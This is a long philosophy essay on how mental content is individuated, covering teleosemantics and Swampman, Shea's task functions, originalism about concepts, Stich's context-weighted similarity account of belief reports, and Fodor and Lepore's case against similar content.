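| Ate beetles, which they detected as small, dark, moving things | Yes: frog food | Yes: something small, dark and moving |
| Ate flies, but detected them as pale flashes | Yes: frog food | No: a pale flash |

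The two frogs in the first row can share a content even though one's ancestors ate flies and the other's ate beetles. Selection favoured snapping because it fed the frogs, and which insect fed them made no difference. This may be surprising, because flies and beetles seem analogous to H2O and XYZ in the case of Oscar and his twin. Someone who holds that the state means *fly* in one frog and *beetle* in the other would need to show that the kind of insect helped to explain why the mechanism spread. The contents differ only if the difference in prey affected selection in a way that the theory counts.

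Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu shows how much a state's content can depend on what a theory counts in its history. The kimu are imaginary creatures, all colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them an inner state, B, that red things trigger. The kimu with the mutation enjoy being in B, so they climb the nearest hill every morning to see the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. On Millikan's theory, B means that there are fewer snorf this way, while on Neander's it means red.

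In a second population, the same mutation might have spread because there was more food on the hilltops. Millikan's theory implies that B has a different content there, although both populations enjoy the same sights and climb the same hills. Pietroski thinks it is wrong to credit the kimu with a thought about snorf, since they might not recognise a snorf if they met one. Millikan accepts the consequence, and Carolyn Price defends it on the ground that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than watching the sunrise. For comparing perceptual states, Neander's answer that B means red in both populations seems preferable. If we planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, kimu from both populations would hurry towards it, as we would expect if she is right. However, her theory then groups these creatures much as a comparison of their causal roles would, and history mainly adds a standard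 for error.

Human beliefs and desires are harder to fit into such a theory. On Papineau's version, a desire's content is the effect for which past selection favoured it, and a belief's content is what must be true if acting on the belief is to satisfy the desire. If a desire for food sends Tom to the fridge, he believes that there is food in the fridge, because going there will satisfy the desire only if there is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who wants to dance around a magnolia tree while wearing two carrots for horns. Probably nobody has ever wanted this before, so the desire has no history of selection. Papineau can answer that it is built from concepts that do have histories, but he must then explain when a thought gets its content from its concepts and when it gets it from a history of its own.

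*Naturalising Representational Content* (Shea 2013) raises a further problem about beliefs for teleosemantics generally. A honeybee's dance sends the bees that watch it to a particular place, and the dance is correct if there is nectar there. People use their beliefs in all kinds of reasoning, so it is less clear that Ana's belief that water is wet has any effect of its own from which we could determine its content.

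### Concepts with a common origin

Sainsbury and Tye's *originalism* makes common descent the whole test. They reject epistemic tests, which concern what a thinker knows or can work out, and semantic tests, which concern meaning or reference. Their condition for sameness is simply:

concept(x) = concept(y) ↔ origin(x) = origin(y)

*R. M. Sainsbury & Michael Tye's "Seven Puzzles of Thought"* (Zeringue, 2012) gives the two philosophers' view of a case from Kripke. Peter hears Paderewski play and thinks that Paderewski is a talented pianist. Later he sees him at a political rally and assumes he is a different man with the same name. Peter has a low opinion of politicians' musical ability, so he thinks that Paderewski has no musical talent. According to Sainsbury and Tye, Peter has used one concept twice while believing he was using two. His thoughts contradict each other, but he may be fully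 rational.

Gwen, by contrast, presumably has two concepts of one man, because "Garth Brooks" and "Chris Gaines" began as separate names. An originalist can therefore distinguish her thoughts without adding modes of presentation to their content. Hedger (2016), in *Sainsbury and Tye Fail to Solve Frege's Puzzle*, objects that originalism does not explain why it is informative to learn that Hesperus is Phosphorus. Peter's case supports the objection. He would be as astonished as Gwen to learn that he had been thinking about one man, yet he has only one concept, so a difference between concepts cannot explain his astonishment. An originalist might explain it instead by the separate stores of information that Peter keeps about the pianist and the politician, but Gwen has separate stores too, and they would explain her surprise without appeal to the origins of the names.

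Originalism is more promising as an account of what different people share. A patient who learns the word "arthritis" from his doctor acquires the doctor's concept, however badly he understands it. Mrs T could have kept her concept of assassination to the end. The theory therefore lets us sort inner symbols into types across people without measuring how similar their roles are. It has more trouble with people whose concepts have no common source. Ana's "água" comes from Latin and Tom's "water" from a Germanic root, and people have surely formed concepts of water more than once. If Ana's and Tom's concepts have separate origins, they are different concepts according to originalism, even though Ana and Tom agree that water is wet.

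An originalist can say that different concepts may have the same reference, and that this is enough for agreement. People can then share a content, in the sense that agreement requires, without sharing a concept. The example of "Madagascar" suggests that sharing a concept may not guarantee sharing a content either. If the sailors' concept and ours have the same origin, they are the same concept, even though theirs was about the mainland and ours is about the island. Otherwise, Marco Polo introduced a new concept by accident, and we need a test for when a mistake counts as an origin.

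### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson described a creature with no past. Particles collide by accident in a swamp and form a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of Davidson. This duplicate, Swampman, goes to Davidson's house, greets his friends and talks about philosophy, and nobody notices the difference. But he has no ancestors, has learned nothing, and has picked up no words from other speakers. Standard teleosemantics implies that none of his inner states has any content, while a minimal theory implies that each is of the same type as the corresponding state in Davidson.

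Many people find it incredible that Swampman has no thoughts. Everyone can agree that some of his states differ from Davidson's, since he cannot remember a life he never led, and Davidson's house is not his. Simpler states are more awkward for teleosemantics. When Swampman looks at a red cup, it is natural to think that something in him represents the cup as red, but teleosemantics implies that nothing does. The difficulty is greater for those who hold that conscious experience depends only on what is inside a person. On their view, if Davidson would have a sensation of red, so will Swampman, and it will presumably seem to him that he sees something red. Fred Dretske avoids this by denying that Swampman is conscious, but few will find that easier to believe.

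Dretske also tries to weaken the original intuition. Suppose a storm in a junkyard assembles a replica of his old car, with a needle on the dashboard that does not move with the amount of petrol in the tank. Nobody designed the needle to do anything, so it has not failed to do anything, even though we may want to call the gauge broken. Perhaps we misjudge Swampman in the same way, because in real life anything so well organised has a history.

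Others hold that the intuition is irrelevant. Millikan and Neander argue that Swampman may have states that only look like thoughts, just as XYZ only looks like water. Papineau, in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman*, says that the case is "not even the start of an objection". Papineau (2022) argues that histories of selection are part of the nature of mental representation. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, denies that teleosemantics can dismiss the case just because Swampman is fictitious, and offers a similar argument that he thinks cannot be dismissed this way.

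The comparison with water shows that an intuition about Swampman could be mistaken, but not that representation has a historical nature. That depends on whether scientists who study representation need to classify states by their past. Cao observes that historical accounts, which make representation depend on how a system came to be, do not fit well with practice in cognitive science and neuroscience. But biologists do use historical kinds, such as species. They also count a failed kidney as a kidney, which they could not do if they classified organs only by what the organs can do now. These examples show that historical classification can be legitimate in science, but Swampman and Davidson would still answer the same question in the same words, and a psychologist who wants one explanation for both answers has to ignore their histories.

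### Shea's recent histories

Shea keeps the historical requirement but shortens the history. In his account, content depends on a system's *task functions*, which are outcomes that meet two conditions. The outcome must be *robust*, meaning that the system produces it in response to a range of inputs and in a range of relevant circumstances. A squirrel that gets to a bird feeder despite wind, falls and a squirrel-proof collar is producing a robust outcome. Something must also explain why the system produces the outcome. Deliberate design is one possibility, but it presupposes a designer with thoughts. Otherwise, the outcome must have become *stabilised* in one of three ways:

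- Producing it contributed to the evolutionary success of systems of that kind.
- Producing it led the system, through learning, to become disposed to produce it.
- Producing it helped the individual organism to stay alive.

The last two can happen within a single life. A child who learns to clap because it makes a parent smile acquires a new task function, regardless of what her ancestors did. A rat that learns to press a lever to stimulate its own brain acquires a task function that is bad for its survival.

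Shea applies this to two macaques that lightning has just created in a swamp. One reliably grasps any grape it sees, and the other reliably reaches 15 degrees to the right of it. At first, neither is making a mistake, because nothing has yet made getting the grape the purpose of the movement. Soon the first macaque has eaten some grapes, which helps to explain why it is still alive and still reaches as it does. If it now misses a grape, it has failed, and misrepresenting the grape's position could explain the failure. Missing grapes has not helped the second macaque survive or keep reaching as it does.

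Shea accepts that swamp creatures have no contents at the moment of creation, but says they soon acquire some. This is more believable than the standard theory's result that they would have none even after a lifetime of learning. Shea rejects replacing history with outcomes that *would* help a creature in the future, because almost any outcome would help in some circumstances, so there would be far too many functions, and because future benefits cannot explain why a creature behaves as it does now. He restricts his account to representations simpler than beliefs and desires, such as those that guide reaching, so it does not establish how soon Swampman could have philosophical opinions. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, suggest that artificial systems could likewise acquire contents through learning.

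On this account, after a week of meals, Swampman's states for guiding his hand to a cup could have the same task functions as Davidson's, and perhaps the same contents, although Davidson's have a far longer history. Conversely, physical duplicates can have different functions, and Shea argues in his 2013 paper that they can even differ in syntax.

Shea's example is a machine that takes two groups of shapes as input. If the first group has two shapes and the second has three, the machine cuts each shape in the first group into three pieces and each shape in the second into two, which gives two sets of six pieces. It then merges the pieces in pairs. The output has six shapes, the product of two and three, and their total area is the sum of the areas of the two groups. If a teacher uses the machine to show children how to multiply, its states represent numbers, and small differences in area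 are irrelevant. If a printer uses a duplicate of the machine to work out how much ink two patterns need, its states represent areas, and the divisions between shapes are irrelevant. Shea concludes that the two machines have different contents and different vehicles, because the differences that separate one symbol from another are not the same in both.

If he is right, a syntactic theorist cannot always tell from the insides of two systems whether they are in states of the same syntactic type. Stich could reply that both descriptions are true of both machines, and that a psychologist may use whichever predicts better. The narrow causal account is even less vulnerable to this objection, since the duplicates would respond identically to every input, whatever people use them for.

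## Similarity of surrounding beliefs, weighed by context

Causal role, reference and history each explain some of our judgements about who believes what, but none explains them all. Mrs T's state kept all three, yet people denied that she still had her belief about McKinley. Helen Keller and a sighted person could share a belief about a cat despite a great difference in causal role. In *A Content Theory of Belief*, Stich proposes that people compare beliefs in several respects, rather than by a single standard, and that the context determines how much each respect counts.

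He aims to describe the ordinary concept of belief, whether or not it is true of anything. He does not offer a definition, and suspects that philosophers have not managed to define anything of interest in two and a half thousand years. He compares his work to that of anthropologists, who explain an unfamiliar concept by showing how it fits into people's practices, and to that of programmers who try to make a computer apply everyday concepts as people do.

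### What a belief report claims

Suppose Tom says, "Andrea believes that lead floats on mercury." On Stich's theory, he is making two claims. The first is that Andrea is in a state that plays the role of a belief. The second is about which belief it is, and Tom specifies this by comparing her state with the state of his own that would lead him to say "Lead floats on mercury."

The natural explanation, that this is the belief Tom would express by *sincerely* saying those words, is circular, because a sincere remark that lead floats on mercury is presumably one caused by the belief that lead floats on mercury. Stich avoids the circularity by assuming that most assertions come about in the same kind of way. A woman may say that Ouagadougou is the capital of Upper Volta because someone has asked her, or because someone has just claimed that Abidjan is. Her beliefs about the conversation differ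 between the two cases, but her belief about the capital helps cause the remark in both, and Stich says that it plays the central role.

Some sentences have probably never been said sincerely. Perhaps nobody has ever sincerely said that Buckingham Palace is full of pickles, but we understand the claim that a confused tourist believes it. Stich therefore appeals to the state that *would* play the central role if the speaker said the words and they were caused in the typical way.

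The words alone do not determine which state this is. In one of Stich's examples, Charlie is pacing up and down outside a building, and an acquaintance explains that Charlie believes his girlfriend has gone to the bank. "Bank" could mean the edge of a river, and "his girlfriend" could refer to any number of women, but nobody on that street would misunderstand. Stich borrows an explanation from Davidson. In "the boy went like *that*", the last word points to a gesture the speaker is making. Davidson suggests that in "Galileo said that the earth moves", the word "that" likewise points to what the speaker utters next. Stich treats the words after "that" in a belief report as a brief piece of acting, whose setting makes clear what they mean. Tom's report then comes to roughly this:

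> Lead floats on mercury. Andrea is in a belief state similar to the one that would typically lie behind my saying *that*.

Stich describes beliefs as "similar" in content where most theories of this kind would say "identical". One of his reasons is that Mrs T lost her memories gradually, so her belief about McKinley became less and less like other people's, and there was no moment at which it stopped matching theirs. Children also acquire beliefs gradually, and there is no particular amount of physics that a child must learn before she believes that E = mc².

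His other main reason is that our judgements vary with our interests. Alice, who can recite E = mc² but knows hardly any physics, is about to appear on a quiz show. Its two producers don't want her to win the grand prize, and one suggests asking her what E equals in Einstein's equation. The other objects that she knows that E = mc². The objection sounds right, but it would sound wrong to say she knows this if she had to use the equation to solve a problem. Judgements of similarity change in the same way. The Soviet Union was more like Canada than Cuba if we are talking about climate, but more like Cuba if we are talking about political systems.

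On Stich's account, we compare beliefs mainly by causal pattern, ideology (the network of surrounding beliefs) and reference. He regards causal pattern as the most basic, because we assume that two states work in somewhat similar ways before we compare anything else. We can also focus on one part of a belief. If two people both say "Abstract art is bourgeois", we may count their beliefs as the same because they have similar ideas of what is bourgeois, even though their ideas of abstract art are very different. If the conversation is about painting, we may instead count the beliefs as different because of what each person thinks abstract art is. Reference also involves more than one factor, because the origin of a speaker's word may point to one thing and his community's usage to another.

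### Isolated beliefs

Stich tests the theory on the examples he had used against the narrow causal account. Mrs T had lost nearly all the beliefs that once surrounded her belief about McKinley, and when we simply ask what she believes, this loss counts heavily against saying that she believes McKinley was assassinated. To show that context matters, Stich imagines that Mrs T sees her husband wired to a chair and hears him scream, apparently from electric shocks. The experimenters tell her that she can stop the shocks by pressing the red button if McKinley was assassinated, or the green button if he was not. She rushes to the red button. Stich finds it almost impossible not to say that she does this because she believes that McKinley was assassinated. Her state is the same as before, but we are now interested in what it leads her to do.

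The example is less decisive than it looks. Someone who has memorised the sentence "quarks have colour" but knows no physics would pass a similar test. We could explain his choice by saying that he remembers which sentence is true, without crediting him with a belief about quarks. The same explanation would work for Mrs T.

In *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, Stich also describes a man who acquires an isolated state, whereas Mrs T was left with one. Scientists of the future have developed a rich new theory, part of which they express by saying "Hydrogen atoms are single-petaled superheterodyning negentropy flowers." By accident, a contemporary of ours called Paul comes to have the inner sentence behind this remark, but none of the rest of the theory. Like Mrs T's state, his inner sentence has the right causal potential, and he may even say the words aloud. Stich thinks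 it clear that Paul does not share the scientists' belief, and that his isolated state hardly counts as a belief. If Paul acquired the rest of the theory one sentence at a time, his state would gradually become more like theirs.

Most children who can recite E = mc² are in much the same position as Paul, so readers who don't trust their judgement about so fanciful a case can consider an ordinary one. Stich says that when his eight-year-old son asserts the equation, the boy's belief seems radically different from the one he will express in the same words if he goes on studying science. The boy needs further beliefs, and acquiring them need not change the causal potential of the one he already has.

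The future scientists are also an in-between case. Like us, they say that the Hindenburg exploded because it was full of hydrogen, but many of their other beliefs about hydrogen are very different from ours. When Stich asked whether the scientists' belief about the airship is the same as ours, people tended to answer "yes and no". This favours his theory over any that requires a definite answer, since on his theory two beliefs should partly match when the surrounding beliefs partly overlap.

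### Broken inferences and faulty colour vision

A causal standard can also be too strict, because it can count differences so small that we normally ignore them. The psychologists Wason and Johnson-Laird showed people four half-covered cards and asked which covers they would have to remove to find out whether every card with a circle on the left also had one on the right. Few people chose the correct two. The participants presumably all began with the same beliefs about this simple task but drew different conclusions, so on a strict causal account their initial beliefs were of different types.

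Larger differences do affect our judgement, as Stich shows with a series of men called Dave<sup>1</sup> to Dave<sup>9</sup>. Each suddenly loses some of his ability to reason but keeps all his inner sentences. Dave<sup>1</sup> can no longer link two conditionals. He believes that if his wife works late she will not feed the dog, and that if she does not feed the dog he must, but he fails to conclude that he must feed the dog if she works late. Dave<sup>2</sup> has the same problem and also cannot reason normally with "or". He believes that the car keys are on his desk or in the kitchen, but when he learns that they are not on the desk, he does not infer that they are in the kitchen.

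Each Dave has more defects than the one before, and Dave<sup>8</sup> fails to make even the simplest inference. He still says that if it is raining he should take his umbrella, and he can believe that it is raining, but he never concludes that he should take his umbrella. Stich is strongly inclined to deny that Dave<sup>8</sup> still believes the conditional. He finds that the men's beliefs gradually become less like ours along the series, with no point at which they stop matching.

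The Daves alone do not refute a causal account, because its defenders could say that sameness of causal role comes in degrees. Stich also uses an example from Bertrand Russell, in which a turkey runs on Christmas Eve towards the farmer who is about to kill it. It seems quite natural to say that the turkey believes it is about to be fed, although Dave<sup>8</sup> probably reasons more like us than any turkey does. If only causal similarity counted, we should be more hesitant to attribute a belief to the turkey than to Dave<sup>8</sup>. On Stich's theory, we attribute the belief to the turkey without hesitation because a rough likeness to us is enough to explain why it runs towards the farmer.

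Another pair of stories concerns a man called Peter, who has severe red-green colour blindness but does not know it. He works in a shop, and after Christmas he sorts the decorations into boxes by colour. He examines a bright green ball and puts it in the box for red ones. His colleague Greg tells him that he can't really believe the ball is red, and that there must be something wrong with his eyes. Stich thinks Greg describes Peter's state of mind correctly.

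Peter later becomes a night watchman at a chemical factory, where he must pull the red lever if the alarm rings. When it rings, a pile of papers is covering the red lever, so Peter pulls a green one. It now seems natural to say that he pulled it because he believed it was red. According to Stich, this story draws attention to how Peter acts on his beliefs, which he does as we do, while the story about the shop draws attention to how he forms them from what he sees, which he does differently.

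The verdict on the factory is convincing, but the verdict on the shop depends on how we interpret Greg's remark. People often say "you can't really believe that" in astonishment about beliefs the other person plainly has. If Greg only means that the ball is obviously green, Peter may believe it is red in both stories, and they would no longer contrast in whether he has that belief.

### Two men called Boris Nogoodnik

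Stich uses a spy story to set surrounding beliefs against causal history. Boris A. Nogoodnik, a KGB agent, decides to kill an American spy, Grimes, and blame a distant relative, an émigré named Boris B. Nogoodnik. He plants clues that point to the émigré. But Grimes recognises his attacker and lives long enough to tell Edgar, an FBI man, "Boris Nogoodnik did it." Grimes has never heard of the émigré, and Edgar had not heard of either Boris before. Edgar follows the clues and comes to believe that the killer lives on Front Street, drives a Fiat and smokes French cigarettes, all of which is true of the émigré. He then has agents watch the house.

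Edgar learned the name "Boris Nogoodnik" from Grimes, who was using it for the KGB agent. But Stich thinks Edgar clearly believes that the émigré killed Grimes, and concludes that similarity in surrounding beliefs has outweighed causal history. He does not claim that it has outweighed reference, because Edgar seems to be *referring* to the émigré when he says "Boris Nogoodnik killed Grimes".

Causal history may still determine what Edgar's belief is about. Evans's historical account traces the source of the information instead of the name. Nearly all of Edgar's information comes, through the planted clues, from the émigré's life, so on this account his belief is plausibly about the émigré. The story counts against the view that a name always refers to the person at the start of the chain of speakers, but not against historical accounts in general.

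Reports that contain words like "he" require an addition to the theory. For example, an onlooker might report that the bear's victim believes that he is being attacked. Under the convention Stich proposes for such reports, the victim's belief must match in reference the belief the onlooker would express as "*He* is being attacked", and match in causal pattern the belief the onlooker would express as "*I* am being attacked". Surrounding beliefs hardly matter, because the victim's view of himself need not resemble anything the onlooker believes. The proposal fits the examples, but it means that some reports involve two comparisons instead of one.

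### Measuring similarity

For a model of similarity, Stich turned to psychology. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, argued that people often judge how alike two things are by matching their features. If A is the set of features of an object a, and B is the set of features of b, his formula is:

S(a, b) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A − B) − βf(B − A)

Here A ∩ B contains the features that the objects share, A − B those that only a has, and B − A those that only b has. The function f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are non-negative weights. For example, we can treat each stroke of a capital letter as a feature with a value of 1. E has four strokes, F has three of the same four, and I has only the upright. If θ is 1 and the other weights are 0.5, then S(E, F) = 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 and S(E, I) = 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so E is more like F than like I.

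Stich says that his measure, unlike Tversky's, must weight features differently in different contexts. But Tversky also held that context affects how much a feature counts, and he tested this by asking people which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Hungary and Poland, 49 per cent chose Sweden and 36 per cent chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, only 14 per cent of another group chose Sweden and 60 per cent chose Hungary. Tversky's explanation is that people sort the countries into groups, and the features they sort by then count for more. On his account, people group Norway with Sweden, which leaves Austria with Hungary.

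A simpler calculation shows how a change of context could reverse our verdict on Mrs T. The figures in the table are invented, and the total is a weighted sum, not an application of Tversky's formula. The top row gives the similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, between Mrs T's state and an ordinary speaker's belief that McKinley was assassinated.

| | Causal pattern | Ideology | Reference | Weighted total |
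|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of Mrs T's state to the speaker's | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | |
| Weights when we ask what she understands | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.44 |
| Weights when she must act on the belief | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.84 |

The total in the middle row is (0.2 × 0.9) + (0.6 × 0.1) + (0.2 × 1) = 0.44. If we credit people with a belief when the total is above, say, 0.6, Mrs T does not believe that McKinley was assassinated when we ask what she understands, but does believe it when she has to choose a button.

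A weighted sum cannot be quite what Stich has in mind. With the weights in the middle row, a state with no causal similarity to the speaker's belief could still score 0.8 if it matched perfectly in the other two respects. Since Stich thinks we presuppose some causal similarity, a better formula would require a minimum score for causal pattern.

The calculation also shows how easily the theory can fit any verdict, since we can choose the weights after we know people's judgements. *Respects for Similarity* quotes Murphy and Medin's 1985 conclusion, drawn from Tversky's work and related studies, that there is "no unique answer" to how similar two objects are. To test Stich's theory fairly, we would therefore have to predict from the context which respects will count before asking people for their judgements, much as Tversky predicted how a third country would change people's choices.

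Stich's own evidence is weaker than this. It consists of his intuitions and the answers of people he described the cases to, and for Dave<sup>8</sup> he reports only his own reaction. He himself thinks that a list of awkward cases can't defeat the causal account and that only a better theory can. The wording of a question may also matter more than he allowed for. When Tversky asked one group which of two pairs of countries was more *similar*, 67 per cent chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal. When he asked another group which pair was more *different*, 70 per cent also chose the two Germanys. People seem to look for shared features when judging similarity and distinctive ones when judging difference. If they judge beliefs in the same way, whether they think two men share a belief may depend on whether they are asked if the men's beliefs are the same or if they are different.

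We also need to know what the features are. *On the similarity of features* objects that Tversky cannot define features independently of context, because people identify them by judging similarity. Beliefs raise a version of this problem, because the features that make up ideological similarity are themselves beliefs that two people may or may not share.

### Degrees and vagueness

Stich considers the objection that similarity comes in degrees but believing something does not. English has the words "taller" and "bluer" but no similar way to say that one person's state is more of a belief that McKinley was assassinated than another's. Stich thinks this is a quirk of grammar. English has no word "couchier" either, but we can easily imagine a row of objects that starts with a couch and ends with something that is not a couch, with no natural place to draw the line. The stages of Mrs T's illness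 form a similar series, in which her state gradually stops counting as the belief that McKinley was assassinated. This was not a loss of confidence, since she answered the question about McKinley without hesitation to the end.

A related objection is that the theory makes all belief reports vague, although some are so precise that a small change in wording makes a true report false. Stich replies that claims about similarity can also be precise in the right context. If a visitor to an art gallery says that a Velázquez portrait of a pope is very similar to a Rembrandt portrait of a Polish nobleman, the remark is vague and would still be true if the nobleman had no earrings. But an expert in the gallery's laboratory who says that a forgery is very similar to the Rembrandt would not say so if the forger had left out the earrings. Belief reports are most precise when they are about someone who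 shares our language and most of our beliefs, and when the exact words he would accept matter to us.

Stich's reply works when the context provides a standard, but in some cases no standard seems satisfactory. He cites an anthropologist's report that the Nuer people believe that a cucumber used in certain rituals is an ox. To understand this, on his theory, we have to imagine a speaker sincerely saying that a cucumber is an ox. We first imagine that the speaker has gone mad, which may be why people who hear such reports sometimes wonder whether the believers can reason. With more effort, we can imagine a sane speaker with very different beliefs about cucumbers, oxen and much else. But we hesitate to use our own words to report the beliefs of someone whose reasoning has broken down or whose other beliefs are so unlike ours. We are inclined to say both that the Nuer believe that a cucumber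 is an ox and that no English sentence expresses what they believe. Stich accepts that our ordinary practice of reporting beliefs sometimes gives inconsistent results, and suggests that it developed for dealing with people much like ourselves.

Animals raise similar doubts, but here Stich thinks that context resolves them. In *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, Stich (1979) called the question of whether they do moot, but four years later he decided that the answer depends on the conversation. When a dog named Fido chases a squirrel and then barks up at an oak, we naturally say that he believes the squirrel is in the tree. We become less sure if someone points out that Fido doesn't know that squirrels are animals and would treat a convincing mechanical squirrel the same way. On Stich's theory, the report can be true in the first conversation and false in the second, even though the dog hasn't changed.

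### Reports that depend on the speaker

If Stich is right about how people attribute beliefs, their practice differs greatly from any classification by causal role. Stich uses one of Fodor's own examples to show how much larger the gap is than Fodor had expected. One computer program simulates the Six Day War and another simulates a game of chess. By coincidence, the two compile to the same machine code, so a computer goes through the same steps whichever one it runs. Those steps don't determine whether a symbol stands for a tank division or a bishop.

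Stich argues that people's senses and limbs do not settle what their thoughts are about. He imagines a society in which everyone, from just after birth, wears tiny television screens over their eyes that alter the colours of things. When a child there faces a ripe tomato, her screens show a green image, but Stich thinks that, if the details are filled in the right way, she believes that the tomato is *red*. To know what someone believes, we have to know the history of her concepts, the practices of her community and her relations to the things around her. Because Stich thinks psychology should classify states by causal role, or something very close to it, he concludes that the ordinary notion of belief has no place in a mature science of the mind.

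That conclusion depends on the autonomy argument or something like it, but Stich has another objection to the ordinary notion. On his theory, a belief report compares the believer with the speaker, so different speakers may describe the same state differently. If a psychologist states laws about people who believe that p, she can apply them only to those whose states are similar enough to her own. Aydede (1993), in *Syntax, Content, and Functionalism*, explains Stich's objection that such a psychology would miss generalisations about children, people from unfamiliar cultures, people with perceptual or cognitive impairments, and the higher animals. A child and a psychologist might follow the same rule of inference, but the psychologist could not say so in these terms if the child's beliefs were too unlike any she could express.

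In *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, Stich describes ordinary talk of beliefs as "projective, context sensitive, observer relative, and essentially dramatic", and says that serious science should not welcome it. Later, in *Reply to Egan*, he acknowledges that his current position on whether scientific psychology has a role for content is "less than clear".

Aydede objects that Stich confuses beliefs with reports of beliefs. Whether we are right to call a shop nearby depends on where we are and whether we have a car, but the shop's distance from the station does not. Belief reports could likewise depend on the speaker even if the states they report do not. This weakens the argument considerably, though we still need an account of what the states' contents are, independently of any speaker. The dissertation *Representational Content in Cognitive Psychology* (1992) argues that scientists do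 not need the everyday notion of content for this. It holds that they can legitimately attribute content to mental states, and that in several fields, including experimental cognitive psychology and the theory of perception, they already use a different notion.

Aydede also argues that if Stich's complaints about content are justified, similar complaints apply to Stich's own syntactic theory. For example, as Dave<sup>1</sup> to Dave<sup>9</sup> lose one inference after another, a syntactic theorist has to decide when their states no longer map to a conditional formula, and she can draw no sharper line than someone deciding what the Daves believe.

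## Whether similar content can replace identical content

Stich thinks that we can report other people's beliefs without finding an exact match for them among our own. Other philosophers have turned to similarity because they worry that exact matches between people may not exist. In *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999), Fodor and Ernie Lepore name Gilbert Harman, Block and Stich as philosophers who suggest that a theory of meaning doesn't need identical contents if it has similar ones. Fodor and Lepore reject this suggestion, and their dispute about it with Paul Churchland led to an early attempt to measure how similar the representations in two neural networks are.

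### The argument from holism

The worry comes from holism about content, the view that a state's content depends on all, or nearly all, of the subject's other states. Gifford (2016), in *Structuring Thought*, summarises an argument that Fodor and Lepore used against holistic theories in 1992. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The content of each of a person's concepts depends on everything she believes.
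2. Practically everyone has some belief that nobody else has.
3. So practically no two people share a concept.

Ana may be the only person who believes that her spare key is under the third flowerpot. If this belief helps to fix the content of all her concepts, her concept of a whale differs from Tom's and from the one she had yesterday, before she hid the key. *How Can I Know What You Think?* (Laakso and Cottrell, 1998) reports that Fodor and Lepore thought holism would make communication, language learning, psychological explanation and scientific progress impossible.

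The argument has a gap, because the content of Ana's concept could depend on all her beliefs without changing whenever one of them does. Similarly, a class's average mark depends on every pupil's mark, but two classes with different marks can have the same average. The argument works only if we add the stronger premise that any difference in belief makes a difference to every content. A holist can reject that premise, but then she has to say which differences leave a content unchanged. Block faces much the same task when he chooses which inferences count towards a conceptual role. Settling for similar contents looks like a way to avoid this task.

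### Three people and a threshold

Suppose Ana, Tom and Priya each have ten beliefs about whales, and we treat two people as having the same concept of a whale if they share at least eight of these beliefs.

| | Beliefs about whales | Number shared with Ana | Number shared with Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 to 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Tom | 3 to 12 | 8 | 10 |
| Priya | 5 to 14 | 6 | 8 |

Ana matches Tom and Tom matches Priya, but Ana does not match Priya. In general, if S(a, b) is the similarity between a and b, and t is the threshold:

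S(a, b) ≥ t and S(b, c) ≥ t do not entail S(a, c) ≥ t

Such a relation is not *transitive*. With a threshold of nine, we would just need a longer series of people to show this, and a threshold of ten would again require identical beliefs.

The failure matters most to a psychologist who wants to state a law about everyone who believes that whales are mammals. She needs a definite group of people, and the threshold does not give her one. If she chooses Tom as the standard, the group includes all three friends, but if she chooses Ana, it excludes Priya. The law would depend on whose concept she started from, which is close to Stich's complaint that belief reports depend on the speaker.

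Small differences in content can also add up when people pass on news. Ana tells Tom something about whales, Tom tells Priya, and Priya tells someone else. Each listener may understand the previous speaker well enough, yet the last may end up with a belief quite unlike Ana's. Similarly, if a concept changes slightly with each line of a long argument, the conclusion may be about something different from the premises. A single conversation is safer because it requires only one comparison, between what the speaker means and what the listener understands.

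### Truth, action and combination

Fodor and Lepore argue that similar content would not serve the main purposes of a theory of meaning. One purpose is to specify when sentences and thoughts are true. A theory of English should imply that "Nixon is dead" is true if and only if Nixon is dead. A theory that links "is dead" only to properties similar to being dead may imply that the sentence is true when Nixon is in a coma on his deathbed. Settling for rough truth does not solve this problem, since dogs are similar to cats but it isn't even roughly true that dogs are cats.

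Explanations of action raise a similar difficulty. If a woman wants a diamond and believes that she can get one only at a certain shop, she will tend to go there. If she believes instead that the shop is the only place to get a zircon, she has no reason to go, even if zircons look very much like diamonds. Fodor and Lepore add that a landscape with a hungry tiger in it may look much like one without a tiger, and that telling such things apart is a large part of what cognition is for.

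These examples show that contents must match exactly *within* a mind, which a defender of similarity can accept. The woman's desire and belief can both contain her inner symbol for diamonds, and another shopper's desire and belief can both contain his. The law about desire and action then applies to both shoppers, even if their symbols have only similar contents.

Fodor and Lepore also argue that similarity cannot explain how the meanings of words determine the meanings of sentences. They point out that "cat" is similar in meaning to part of "the leopard is on the mat", since cats and leopards are both felines. Part of that sentence is similar in meaning to part of "the explosion caused a lot of damage", since leopards and explosions are both dangerous. But nothing in the sentence about the explosion is similar in meaning to "cat". The example shows that if one thing is similar to a second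 in one respect, and the second is similar to a third in another, the first need not be similar to the third. It does not show that sentences fail to inherit similarities from their own words, because neither sentence is part of the other.

Their remarks on translation come closer to the difficulty. A translator's manual can list only finitely many pairs of words, so it needs rules to extend the list to infinitely many sentences. Suppose one language has a word for people aged 18 or over, and another has a word for people aged 19 or over. The two words apply to almost the same people, and a translator would be happy to pair them. But "adults under 19" then applies to every 18-year-old in the first language and to nobody in the second. Similar parts can therefore form wholes that have nothing in common, in thought as well as in language.

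### Counting shared beliefs

Numbering the beliefs in the table about whales assumes that we can already tell when two people have the same belief. Suppose that belief 5 is that whales breathe air. Ana and Tom share it only if they have the same concepts of whales, breathing and air. But we were counting shared beliefs to find out whether they have the same concept of a whale. If their concepts of air are merely similar too, we have to count the beliefs they share about air, and those contain further concepts. Either the counting never ends, or it leads back to whales, or at some point two contents are the same. On this argument, similarity of content presupposes identity of content. Tversky's formula for similarity also requires identity, because A ∩ B contains only features that both objects have.

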